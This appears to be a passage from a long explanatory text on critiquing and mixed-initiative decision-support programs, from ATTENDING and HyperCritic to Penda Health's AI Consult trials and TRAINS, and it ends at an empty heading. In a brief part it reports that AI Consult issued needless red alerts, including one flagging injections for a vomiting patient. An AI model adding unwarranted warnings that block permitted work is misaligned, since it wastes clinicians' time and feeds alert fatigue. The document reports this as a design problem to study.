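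A differential critic for pumps could reuse the old diagnostic rules. If boxes were blocking the air intake, it would still conclude that the thermal cut-out needed replacing, and would wrongly comment that the technician's plan left a faulty part in place. The program would be as brittle as before, although it now gave criticism instead of answers. An analytic critic would comment only on the slower fan, and would do so correctly even though its builders had never considered that boxes might block the intake.

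Differential critiquing is better at finding omissions, because comparing the two solutions reveals any step that the program's includes and the user's lacks, without a separate rule for each omission. But a difference isn't necessarily a fault, since two kitchens can have completely different layouts and both work well. The method therefore suits problems with a standard answer, while the analytic method suits those with many good ones. Hagglund added that an analytic critic can cope with experts who disagree, because it can evaluate the same plan against each school of thought.

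### ATTENDING and the choice of anaesthetic

In anaesthesia, many plans are acceptable and practice varies between doctors. Perry Miller of Yale's department of anesthesiology (not Randolph Miller of INTERNIST-1) built ATTENDING, a critiquing program for the field. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), he objected that programs which simulate a doctor's decision-making in effect tell doctors how to practise. He expected critiquing to have social, medical and legal advantages. Another of his papers, *ATTENDING*, stated cautiously that the approach "may prove more acceptable clinically".

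Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*, explain that the doctor used the program's menus to enter details of the patient, the operation and the plan. The plan covered any drugs given beforehand, putting the patient to sleep (induction), placing a breathing tube, and maintaining anaesthesia during surgery.

ATTENDING stored the possible plans as a set of networks, in which each link represented an action. The top network offered choices such as general or regional anaesthesia, and lower ones contained the decisions within each choice. A complete plan was a path through the networks. Every link also listed that technique's risks in different kinds of patient.

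Rennels and Miller describe a man with severe asthma who needs an operation and may have too little blood in circulation. The doctor proposes to put him to sleep with thiopental. ATTENDING follows the doctor's path to the thiopental link and finds two risks that apply to him. His airways might tighten because of the asthma, and his blood pressure might fall because of the low blood volume.

The program then examines other paths that might carry less risk. Ketamine, an alternative for the same step, helps with both problems because it widens the airways and supports blood pressure. ATTENDING uses stored words and sentence fragments to assemble a paragraph that names the two risks of thiopental and gives the two reasons for considering ketamine, but the doctor makes the final choice.

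This case is easy because ketamine is better on both counts. Suppose the man also had severe heart disease, which ketamine could aggravate by making his heart beat faster. Each drug would then carry a risk, and counting the risks would not settle which drug was better. ATTENDING made a rough assessment from the lists and could refine it with further rules that considered the context. An earlier program by Harrison and Johnson left such conflicts to the anaesthetist. It had about a thousand rules, most of which linked one detail about the patient to one recommendation, such as avoiding a class of drugs, and some of the recommendations could contradict each other.

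Miller extended the approach to patients on ventilators with VQ-ATTENDING, which began by inferring the goals of treatment. In one example, a patient has dangerously low blood oxygen and raised pressure inside the skull. The doctor proposes to leave the oxygen supply at 60 percent and slightly increase the pressure that the ventilator maintains in the lungs between breaths. VQ-ATTENDING lists adequate oxygen as the main goal, and avoiding the toxic effects of too much oxygen and the risks of high pressure as secondary goals. It suggests trying pure oxygen first, because extra pressure in the lungs could raise the pressure in the skull further.

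This advice might not be relevant if the doctor had a different goal. Rennels and Miller acknowledged the problem and suggested that a program might comment on the doctor's goals as well as the means of reaching them. To do so, it would need to get those goals from the doctor instead of supplying its own.

Rennels and Miller described all these programs as research prototypes, none in clinical use. They explained that computer scientists often build a partial solution to find the difficulties. ATTENDING succeeded by that standard. It showed that a program could take a doctor's plan, find risks relevant to the patient and describe them in readable prose. But a published example can't show how often the comments would be right for other patients, or whether doctors would improve their plans after reading them. Miller also used ATTENDING experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists, which is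 safer because a teacher can correct a bad comment before anyone acts on it.

### Why ONCOCIN changed from consultation

Langlotz and Shortliffe adopted critiquing after doctors had used their program, ONCOCIN, as a consultant. ONCOCIN, developed at Stanford, advised on cancer chemotherapy. The treatment followed protocols, detailed plans specifying the drugs, the doses and when to reduce the doses. In the original version, the doctor entered the patient's test results and ONCOCIN recommended a treatment.

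The doctors often preferred a slightly different treatment and became annoyed at having to change or override the program's recommendation. In 1983 Langlotz and Shortliffe therefore described a version in which the doctor entered a treatment first. The program then worked out what the protocol required, compared the two treatments and commented on differences that mattered. This method, called differential critiquing, suited the problem because the protocol supplied a standard answer.

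Suppose the protocol calls for 148 mg of one drug and 60 mg of another because the patient's white-cell count is low. The doctor enters 150 mg and 120 mg. In the consultation version, she would have to correct both of the program's figures to get the treatment she wanted. The critiquing version should ignore the 2 mg difference and prompt her to recheck the second dose. She may have overlooked the blood count, or she may have a newer result that the program lacks.

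Both versions could use the same medical knowledge, so the change did not compensate for gaps in it. It mainly helped doctors by sparing them from dealing with the program when they and the protocol agreed. In an invented example, a doctor whose treatments differed trivially from the protocol for 30 patients in 100 and seriously for five would see five comments instead of making 35 corrections. The definition of a trivial difference matters because if the designers set the threshold too high, the program will silently pass over errors.

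ONCOCIN's history is a better reason to try critiquing than Miller's general argument, because it began with complaints from people who had used a consultation program. But they complained that the program was annoying, and a less annoying program doesn't necessarily lead to better treatment. The doctors may also have been annoyed at having to retype doses, which a better editing screen could have fixed.

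### HyperCritic and the existing record

A doctor who has to describe both the patient and the plan to a critiquing program may spend more time typing than with a consultation program. Van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing based on computer-stored medical records*, removed this work with HyperCritic, a program that commented on how Dutch general practitioners treated high blood pressure. It took all its data from the electronic records that the doctors already kept.

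No one entered a plan into HyperCritic, so the program had to find it by searching the record for actions such as starting a drug, raising a dose or adding one drug to another. It then applied four kinds of check to each action. The examples in the table are simplified, and some are only illustrations.

| Kind of check | What the program looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A step that should have come before the action | Ruling out pregnancy before giving radioactive iodine |
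| Selection | A reason why the choice may be unsuitable | A beta blocker for a patient with Raynaud's disease |
| Monitoring | A follow-up that should have taken place | A blood test after starting a drug that can lower potassium |
| Responding | A development that calls for action | A persistent cough in a patient taking captopril |

The Raynaud's example comes from an older American program, CARE. Raynaud's disease reduces the blood supply to the fingers, and beta blockers can make it worse, so CARE had a rule that warned against giving them to patients with the disease. A warning about another drug required another rule. In HyperCritic, van der Lei separated the checking procedure from the medical facts. For any drug the doctor starts, the program looks up the known reasons against using it, checks the patient's record for each, and reports any it finds. To cover a new drug, the builders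 only have to add the facts about it.

Reading the record saves time, but the record leaves out much of what the doctor was thinking. Clement McDonald, who developed CARE, called the computer record "only a pale reflection of the patient's true state". Van der Lei pointed out that it reflects the doctor's reasoning just as poorly. A doctor may prescribe a beta blocker to a patient with mild Raynaud's because the patient couldn't tolerate the alternatives. HyperCritic will produce a warning about a risk she has already considered if she doesn't record that reason, and it will produce no warning if nobody recorded the Raynaud's.

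In *Critiquing Physician Decision Making Using Data from Automated Medical Records* (1990), van der Lei, Musen and colleagues studied why HyperCritic had failed to reproduce 142 comments. In a 1991 *Lancet* article, they compared the program with physicians who reviewed records, using an "index of merit" equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A reviewer who makes 70 percent of the justified comments and 10 percent of the unjustified ones would score 0.7 + 0.9 − 1, or 0.6. HyperCritic scored 0.62, while individual physicians scored between 0.3 and 0.56.

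This is much stronger evidence than a published example because it covers the program's misses and false alarms as well as its successes. But like the test of MYCIN on written cases, it measured only the quality of the advice. The thesis also compared HyperCritic with the majority opinion of physicians, so a good comment that only one perceptive specialist would make counts as a mistake.

Before building a later critic, Kuilboer, van der Lei and colleagues examined whether such a system should ask doctors for reasons missing from the record (*Simulating an integrated critiquing system*, 1998). General practitioners supplied extra information on request, but it led to few changes, so the researchers chose a design that asked no questions. They also found that the doctors often disagreed strongly with comments about prescriptions even when they considered the comments relevant. A count of relevant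 comments would therefore overstate how many the doctors were likely to act on.

### Kitchen layouts in CRACK and JANUS

Gerhard Fischer's group at the University of Colorado chose kitchen design for its critiquing programs, a field with no protocol or standard answer. Clients often discover what they want only when they see a layout they dislike. In the group's first kitchen program, CRACK, the user selected appliances from a palette and placed them on a floor plan, and the program used analytic rules to check the arrangement. CRACK's successor, JANUS, is the main example in *Critics*.

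One rule in JANUS checked whether the sides of the "work triangle", the path between the sink, the stove and the refrigerator, added up to no more than 23 feet. Suppose a designer puts the stove 6 feet from the sink, and the refrigerator 9 feet from the stove and 10 feet from the sink. The total is 25 feet, so the rule triggers a message. If she moves the refrigerator to 7 feet from the stove and 8 feet from the sink, the total falls to 21 feet, which is within the limit. To make this comment, the program needs only the positions of three objects and no information about the client's budget, the colour of the cupboards or where the washing machine will go.

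A limit of 23 feet looks arbitrary unless the user can find out the reason for it. CRACK had brief explanations, but JANUS linked its messages to a collection of recorded arguments. The designer could go from a message to the design question behind it and read possible answers, with reasons for and against each one. For example, an argument for a compact triangle might be that the cook walks less, and one against it might be that two people cooking together get in each other's way. A designer whose clients always cook together has a good reason to disregard the message.

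JANUS gave the user a better basis for disagreeing than MYCIN, whose WHY command could only replay a rule. But people had written all of JANUS's arguments in advance, so it couldn't respond to an objection that nobody had recorded. JANUS therefore fell short of the conversations between advisers and clients that Finin and colleagues described, in which a client could raise any fact and get an answer.

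JANUS also let users change what it checked without writing code. A designer could add a microwave oven to the palette and then use a form to specify which appliances it should be near. She could also modify an existing rule for a client with unusual needs, such as someone who cooks from a wheelchair. This partly answers the complaint about brittle programs, because the person who discovers a gap can fill it. However, a user tired of a warning about a stove beside a door can also remove it, so safety rules probably need more protection than convenience rules.

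Hagglund describes later work in which Fischer's group combined generic, specific and interpretative critics. A generic critic applies to any kitchen, and a specific one depends on what the client has asked for. An interpretative critic judges the layout from a particular point of view, such as resale value. The combination helps with the problem of unstated goals if the client can state some of them.

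Like ATTENDING, the kitchen programs showed only that critiquing was workable. Testing whether the critic led to better kitchens would have required giving similar designers the same brief, some with the critic and some without, and having judges rate the layouts without knowing which designers had used it.

### When a critic is the better choice

Fischer, Lemke and colleagues preferred a critic to an autonomous expert system when nobody understands a field well enough to write down all its principles, when the field is so large that collecting the knowledge would take too long, or when people can't fully specify a problem until they have tried to solve it. Kitchen design meets the last condition, and internal medicine as a whole arguably meets the first two.

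A critic can work with incomplete knowledge because its checks don't depend on each other. Suppose a diagnostic program needs a chain of ten rules to reach each diagnosis, and its builders have written 95 percent of the rules. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that all ten rules are there is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the program will fail to reach about four diagnoses in ten. A critic with 95 percent of its checks will miss only about one comment in twenty. Hagglund noted that people can therefore start using a critic while its knowledge base is still growing.

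Analytic critics have this advantage. A differential critic needs a complete solution before it can compare anything. It also has to handle the many different plans users might propose, which is why Hagglund thought a critic was typically harder to build than a conventional expert system for the same application. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schwartz and colleagues' view that examining a plan is easier than creating one. Checking a plan for a few well-understood dangers is fairly easy, but a program that can discuss any plan and recommend the best alternative has to do everything an expert system does and more.

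A critic's usefulness also depends on what the user knows. Silverman and Wenig thought critics were ideal when users could already produce their own solutions to a recurring problem. They distinguished facts an expert has learned but overlooked from those she never learned. A comment can remind an experienced anaesthetist about a patient's asthma, but a beginner who has never heard of ketamine needs teaching before the same comment is useful.

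The market for critiquing programs is limited because users must first propose a plan of their own. Companies often bought expert systems for inexperienced staff, who would struggle to produce a useful plan for the program to critique. Where the task is routine and the program is reliable, asking for a plan may only waste time. Digital, for example, had no reason to have its staff configure computers by hand for XCON to critique.

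### Late comments, interruptions and missing warnings

A critic that waits for a finished plan may comment too late. By the time the designer runs the check, she may have shown the layout to her client and asked a plumber for a price, and moving the sink is then expensive. HyperCritic could not avoid this problem, because a prescription appeared in the record only after the doctor had decided on it.

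An active critic can comment sooner, but it may interrupt. Suppose a kitchen designer moves the sink and gets a warning that the dishwasher is no longer beside it, when she was already about to move the dishwasher. After enough unnecessary warnings, she may close each message without reading it or turn the critic off. To avoid such interruptions, the program would need some sign that she had finished a stage of the work, and a mouse click provides little evidence of that. Irandoust observes that people may find a critic helpful or a hindrance, much like recommendations from colleagues.

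A missing comment is potentially more dangerous, because the user can't tell that anything is missing. When ATTENDING produces no objection to a plan, the plan may be safe, or the lists may omit its risk. A user who takes the lack of comment as approval might stop checking.

As an invented example, suppose 100 of a technician's plans each contain a serious fault, and she finds 50 of the faults by checking her own work. A critic has rules for 60 of the faults and detects all 60. If she keeps checking and finds half of the remaining 40, together they catch 80. If she stops checking, they catch only the critic's 60, which is still more than she caught alone. But if the critic has rules for only 40, she would do better without it unless she kept checking. A critic with incomplete knowledge can therefore be useful, but only as long as its users realise that the knowledge is incomplete.

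Critiquing may also keep people attached to their first idea. Silverman and Wenig wanted the program to explain differences in the way that disrupted the user's solution least. That makes a comment easier to accept, but it encourages the user to repair a plan when she might do better to abandon it. In Layton and colleagues' experiment, a critic that commented on each leg might have helped the pilot who turned east early to adjust that route several times without leading him to consider the better route to the west.

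A program could show such a user a completely different plan after he had worked out his own. He would already have thought about the problem and could compare the two plans. But the program would then need to produce a good plan by itself, which analytic critics were meant to avoid.

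## Tests of whether critiquing improves decisions

The anaesthesia and kitchen programs showed that a computer could comment sensibly on a person's plan, but they did not show that the comments led to better plans. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested whether critiquing improved the decisions of medical technologists, the laboratory staff who check a patient's blood before a transfusion. They described their experiment as one of the few to evaluate critiquing with practitioners doing real-world tasks. Smith had also worked on the flight-planning experiment, in which some pilots accepted a computer's poor route.

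### Finding an antibody in a patient's blood

Red blood cells carry surface markers called antigens, which vary from person to person. Someone who has had a transfusion or a pregnancy may have developed antibodies against an antigen that their own cells lack. If they later receive blood with that antigen, the antibodies can destroy the transfused cells, which sometimes kills the patient. The technologist has to find out which antibodies the patient has.

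She mixes the patient's serum, the liquid part of the blood, with several samples of donor cells whose antigens she knows. The cells clump if the serum contains an antibody to one of their antigens. A real panel has more cells and many more antigens than this invented one:

| Donor cells | Antigen K | Antigen E | Antigen Jka | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Clumping |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No reaction |
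| 3 | No | No | Yes | No reaction |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Clumping |

Sample 2 carries K and didn't react, so she rules out an antibody to K. Sample 3 rules out Jka in the same way. That leaves E, and both samples that carry E clumped. She can then check that the patient's own cells lack E, since people don't normally make antibodies against their own antigens.

This method can go wrong when an antibody is weak. A weak antibody to Jka may clump only cells with a double dose of the antigen, inherited from both parents. If sample 3 has a single dose, its failure to react doesn't rule out the antibody. The patient may have antibodies to both E and Jka, and a technologist who has crossed out Jka could approve blood that will harm the patient.

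The critiquing program can detect when the technologist crosses out E after misreading a result, names E without having ruled out K, or names K although sample 2 didn't react. It can do this without identifying the antibody itself.

### When the computer did part of the work

In an initial study, Guerlain's group compared a critic with a partially automated system, which did some of the reasoning for the technologist. Irandoust reports that technologists at every level of competence made more errors with the automated system on a case where the computer's knowledge was inappropriate.

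The weak antibody shows how such a system could cause an error. Suppose the system crosses out Jka as soon as sample 3 fails to react. The technologist then sees a shorter list of candidates that omits the correct one. Rouse's network aid similarly crossed out components that couldn't be faulty, but it was never wrong.

Guerlain and colleagues thought that technologists with different levels of knowledge missed the problem for different reasons. Those who had never learned the computer's strategy probably couldn't tell when it was unsuitable. Those who used a similar strategy may have misunderstood what knowledge was built into the computer, because the automated system gave them no regular feedback to correct them. Those with as much knowledge as the computer may have relied on it too much. If these explanations are right, training would help the first group but do little for the last.

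With a critic, the technologist crosses out antibodies herself. If she leaves Jka open because the reactions look weak, a critic with no rule about weak antibodies might wrongly flag her work as unfinished. She has just thought about Jka, so she is well placed to see why the flag is wrong. If she wrongly crosses out Jka, the same critic won't comment, so her mistake goes uncorrected, although the critic didn't cause it.

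### A critic compared with no help

In the experiment published in 1995, one group of technologists solved four cases with the critic and a control group solved them with no decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed cases much less often. If the critic made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than five times in a million. A fuller report of the experiment in 1999 showed that the critic had eliminated misdiagnosis on three of the four cases.

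In one case that the program was not fully competent to handle, Guerlain and colleagues found only a "trend" towards better performance. The technologists with the critic did better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Guerlain and colleagues contrasted this with how people usually struggle to recover from the faulty reasoning of a brittle, partly automated system. The result is encouraging because the critic at least didn't seem to make matters worse. However, it comes from a single case, and another gap in the program's knowledge might have produced more misleading comments.

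The three successes are strong evidence that a competent critic is better than no help, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a program that gives answers. If a program can solve a case, a technologist who accepts its answer will also get the case right. The two designs should differ most when the program is wrong. The initial study's direct comparison therefore matters more to Woods's argument than the larger effect in the later experiment, even though the comparison also depended on very little material.

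A technologist who knows that a program is checking her work may be more careful, and a printed checklist might have prevented some of the same omissions. As with the computer for abdominal pain, separating these effects would require another control group that used only the checklist.

### Timing and unwelcome criticism

In *Expert Critics in Engineering Design*, Silverman and Mezher (1992) complained that existing critics delivered their comments in a batch after the user had finished a task. They thought this approach was too limited and too often frustrated users, and they blamed inaccurate guidance from critiquing theory.

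Silverman's *Building a better critic* (1992) drew on applications and experiments in several fields to propose adding "influencers", which offer positive criticism before or during the work. In the blood bank, an influencer might remind the technologist, before she starts ruling out antibodies, to use double-dose cells. A conventional critic would object only after she had used a single-dose cell.

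A reminder prevents wasted work, but it also goes to people who would have done the right thing anyway. Silverman's method combined influencers with sets of questions and a library of errors and corrections, so its success in an application can't be credited to timing alone. It was also designed to help experts put their knowledge into a computer, and they can stop to consider a comment more easily than a technologist with a patient waiting for blood.

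People may also resist a comment because it contradicts them. Irandoust describes work by Klaczynski and colleagues in which people readily accepted information that supported their beliefs but analysed threatening information at length, sometimes until they had refuted it. A critic mostly gives users information that threatens their beliefs. Users could therefore reject good comments, but they might also catch bad ones, since they would examine a criticism more closely than a suggestion they agreed with.

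In another study that Irandoust cites, experienced designers often explained their decisions when they disagreed with a critic. They didn't necessarily change the design, but their explanations could help the program's builders find a missing rule. The builders don't get these explanations if users can only close the critic's messages.

### Prescribing alerts and overrides

Many doctors now use a simple kind of critic, the prescribing alert. When a doctor enters a drug, the program checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and displays a warning if it finds a problem. The doctor can accept or override the warning. Doctors override a large share of these warnings, often because they already know about the risk. For example, a patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble.

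A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring good advice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and a program warns about 18 of these and 162 safe ones. A doctor who judges every warning correctly will override 162 of the 180, or 90 percent. A colleague who closes them all unread will override 100 percent. The first doctor avoids 18 dangerous prescriptions and the second avoids none, although their override rates differ by only 10 percentage points.

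Nine out of ten warnings waste the first doctor's time, so she too may start closing them unread, which is known as alert fatigue. Guerlain (2002), in *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies*, recommended that critics watch for conditions that are generally rare but need attention. She called this and her other design strategies "by no means foolproof". Hughes and Jackups, in *Clinical Decision Support for Laboratory Testing*, write that computer support has improved doctors' use of laboratory tests, but individual applications often fail.

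### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a critic that uses a large language model instead of hand-written rules. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed AI Consult and what happened when about half its clinicians used it.

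Penda already had a rule-based system with reminders for some common conditions. Within a year of its introduction, adherence to guidelines rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent, while other efforts to improve care were also under way. But the rules covered only a small part of what clinicians dealt with. A language model can comment on almost any written note, so Penda didn't have to write a separate rule for each mistake.

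The first version of AI Consult was a passive critic. Clinicians had to click a button to get comments, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. The second version runs automatically when a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. It sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns one of three results:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
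- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red means a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. She can still leave her decision unchanged.

Much of the design work concerned when to interrupt. Penda first tried running the check when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Silverman and Mezher had found the same weakness in critics that ran only after a task was finished. When Penda tested earlier checks, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of the half-written next section, which produced another red alert.

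Penda also had to lower its standards for a complete medical history, because the model kept issuing red alerts about details that clinicians in a busy clinic didn't normally record. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was about to appear.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. For the other clinicians, the tool ran without displaying anything, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have issued. A panel of 108 physicians then rated notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

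The next table covers the main period, from March to mid-April. The error rates are approximate, worked out from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
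| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are useful improvements, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half the visits with AI Consult. Two physicians rating the same visit also often disagreed about what counted as an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance.

The physicians could judge only what the clinician had written. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, and their median length was about 600 characters at the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who examined a child's throat but didn't record it might appear to have made an error, and a reminder to write it down would remove the apparent error without changing the child's care. More complete notes could explain part of the large improvement in medical histories, but they are a less convincing explanation for the physicians' finding that clinicians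 with the tool prescribed fewer wrong drugs.

The alerts did little at first. During the opening weeks, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with at least one red result unresolved, although only one group could see these results. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how often they left red results unresolved compared with others. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red result fell to 20 percent in the group with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent in the other. Treatment errors were 4 percent lower with AI Consult in the first month, a difference that could have been chance, and 13 percent lower afterwards.

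The later figure therefore measures the combined effect of the critic and a campaign to get people to use it. Sutton had suspected that feedback to doctors accounted for some of the benefit of the abdominal-pain computer, and the same may be true here. A clinic that installs the same software without the coaching should expect a smaller effect.

Clinicians with AI Consult also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which at least one part of the record got a red alert on its first check fell from 45 to 35 percent, while the other group showed no such decline. Korom and colleagues took this as a sign of learning, the opposite of the loss of skill that Bainbridge and Woods feared. But the decline may partly reflect clinicians learning what to write to avoid a red alert. Turning the tool off and rating their work again would show how much skill they had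 gained.

The extra checking made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Some clinicians complained about unwanted alerts, including one who got a red result for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. The study wasn't independent, because OpenAI paid for it, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the notes, although the blind ratings limit the influence this could have had.

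### Effects on patients

It is not clear that AI Consult helped patients recover. About eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek help elsewhere, perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

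The study's safety reports illustrate two ways a critic can fail to help. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician may not have seen them, because alerts didn't display reliably in the first weeks. In another case, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and the program failed to suggest a safer one. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the program's advice had caused harm.

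A later randomised trial measured patients' outcomes more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Some of the researchers were again Penda staff.

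Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. But the patients were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 percent of the first group and 9 percent of the second. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The true effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the results rule out a large benefit over two weeks but not a small one.

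Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the group with AI Consult. Better decisions may have had little effect on the main outcome because most patients in both groups did well. Some benefits would also take longer than two weeks to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinician thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a defect. A child like him could benefit greatly without noticeably changing the average for thousands of patients with coughs and fevers.

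The trial also gives unusually direct evidence about overrides. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Of the remaining 716 responses, at least 484 came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice, since only 232 had refused it completely. Counting only overrides would therefore miss most of the responses that the experts considered wrong. Many of these clinicians acted on only part of a good comment, unlike a doctor who sensibly closes a warning about a familiar pair of drugs.

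The experts judged 42 of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These alerts are the most useful for testing whether people reject a critic's mistakes, but there were too few to settle the question. Neither study at Penda included clinicians who received the model's own diagnosis instead of comments on theirs. Adding such a group would allow a direct comparison of critic and adviser with the same model, clinics and patients. The comparison would be most informative if experts also identified the visits where the model was wrong, and the researchers compared how often each group of clinicians made the same mistake.

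## Prototypes that share control between person and computer

A critic such as AI Consult lets the user lead. In the 1990s, several research groups built programs for mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the program may propose a goal, raise a question or take over part of the work as the task requires.

In the pump example, a mixed-initiative program could comment on the technician's plan, as a critic does. It could also propose switching to the standby pump, prompt her for the amount of water the plant needs by morning, and then leave the choice to her. She could have it work out the valve settings while she looked at the motor.

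Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the term "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell used it for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and note that researchers still disagree about its definition. According to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a collection of short essays, each party contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, set a stricter condition, that goals can come from either the user or the system. A critic doesn't meet this condition because it can act only after the user has a plan.

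### A railway plan made in conversation

James Allen, George Ferguson and their colleagues at the University of Rochester wanted a program that could share control as human advisers and their clients do. They began by recording people solving planning problems together. According to Ferguson, the collection contains 98 dialogues with 34 speakers.

*Planning in Complex Worlds via Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Schubert and Ferguson, 1997) reports an informal analysis of one hour of this talk. Only 23 percent of it suggested a course of action, while 25 percent evaluated or compared options. The speakers spent the rest establishing facts, checking that they had understood each other, summarising, and discussing how to tackle the problem. Most AI planning programs of the time did only one of these jobs, turning a fully stated goal into a series of actions.

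The group's first prototype, TRAINS-95, helped a user send railway engines to cities on a map of the eastern United States. It followed four steps: settle on one goal, collect any constraints, produce a complete route as soon as possible, and let the user accept or criticise it. If the user criticised the route, the system returned to the second step. Allen and colleagues called this "look then leap", in contrast to planners that delay each decision as long as they can. They compared it to a committee that starts from a rough draft because members find it easier to discuss something definite.

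In one recorded session, the user needed trains in Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal. She started by sending the Chicago train to Detroit. The program drew a route through Toledo and warned that bad weather there would add five hours. She accepted the delay and moved on to the train from Atlanta to Syracuse. The program couldn't find a route that long, so it prompted her for one, and she proposed going through Charleston and Pittsburgh. The route it drew also passed through Cincinnati, where construction was holding up traffic. After another warning, she changed the route to go through Charleston and Buffalo.

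The user chose the order of the goals, but the program mentioned the delays without being asked and took the lead when it needed a route. She could also reject its objection about Toledo in a few words and keep the rest of the plan, which the consultation model did not allow.

A drawback of proposing a solution immediately is that users see the program's route before they have thought about alternatives, as the pilots did with the automatic flight planner. TRAINS-95 made routes easy to change, but that helps only users who see a reason to change them.

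### Sixteen students and a deliberately weak planner

In *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, Allen, Miller and colleagues tested TRAINS-95 with 16 computer science students who had never used it. After a 2.4-minute tutorial and a little practice, each student attempted five problems. They alternated between speaking and typing for the first four, then chose which to use for the fifth.

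The students met the stated goals in 73 of the 80 attempts. Solving a problem by speech took 68 percent of the time it took by keyboard, and the routes were of similar quality, even though the speech recogniser got about 30 percent of the words wrong. In one session it turned "no" into "now". The program inferred from the trains' positions that the user couldn't be extending the route, so it treated the remark as a correction.

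All seven failures happened with speech. Twelve students chose speech for the last problem, bringing the number of spoken attempts to 44, and about one in six failed. In four of the failures, the program took a garbled rejection as acceptance and then treated the student's attempts to improve the route as extensions of it. In the other three, the students misinterpreted what the program had done and stopped because they thought they had finished. Horvitz (2007), in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, explains more generally that people working together have to reach a common understanding of the situation and of each other's contributions, a process psychologists call grounding. Frequent changes in who leads give the two parties more chances to form different ideas of what they have agreed.

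The experiment compared speech with typing but did not compare shared control with any other design. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret because the group had deliberately weakened the program. It could plan only stretches of route up to about four links long, and it chose among them at random. Allen and colleagues acknowledged that they could easily have built a perfect route planner for such a simple map, and that it would have solved each problem as soon as the user stated the goals.

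The designers argued that nobody is likely to build a perfect planner for a realistic problem, because the starting situation is too large to describe, the goals change as people see what is possible, and managers follow principles they can't put into numbers. This is a good argument for involving a person in a military supply operation. But the students were making up for a weakness the designers had built in, so their success can't show that real planners need the same kind of help.

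The prototype was more useful for finding out which parts of the work were difficult, something researchers could hardly have learned from a paper design. The group had expected trouble getting the program to produce suitable sentences, but simple templates were good enough. Handling corrections was harder, as the misheard rejections show.

The next system, TRIPS, dealt with harder problems. In its main scenario, a hurricane is approaching the imaginary island of Pacifica, and the user has to evacuate the population by truck and helicopter. If the user ordered "the truck" sent to a town called Delta and there were two trucks, the program could infer that the user meant the one that wasn't already there. It could also simulate a plan to look for problems before anyone carried it out.

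Ferguson and Allen (1999) wrote in *TRIPS* that the person and the system together could solve harder problems faster than either could alone. That is the standard Woods set for a joint cognitive system, but they gave no figures to support the claim. Their evacuation scenario would have suited a test. Ferguson and Allen (2000) explain in *The Pacifica Domain* that it is clear when the plan is complete, that its quality is easy to measure by time or violated constraints, and that researchers can make the problem harder until TRIPS can't solve it alone.

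### When to act on a guess

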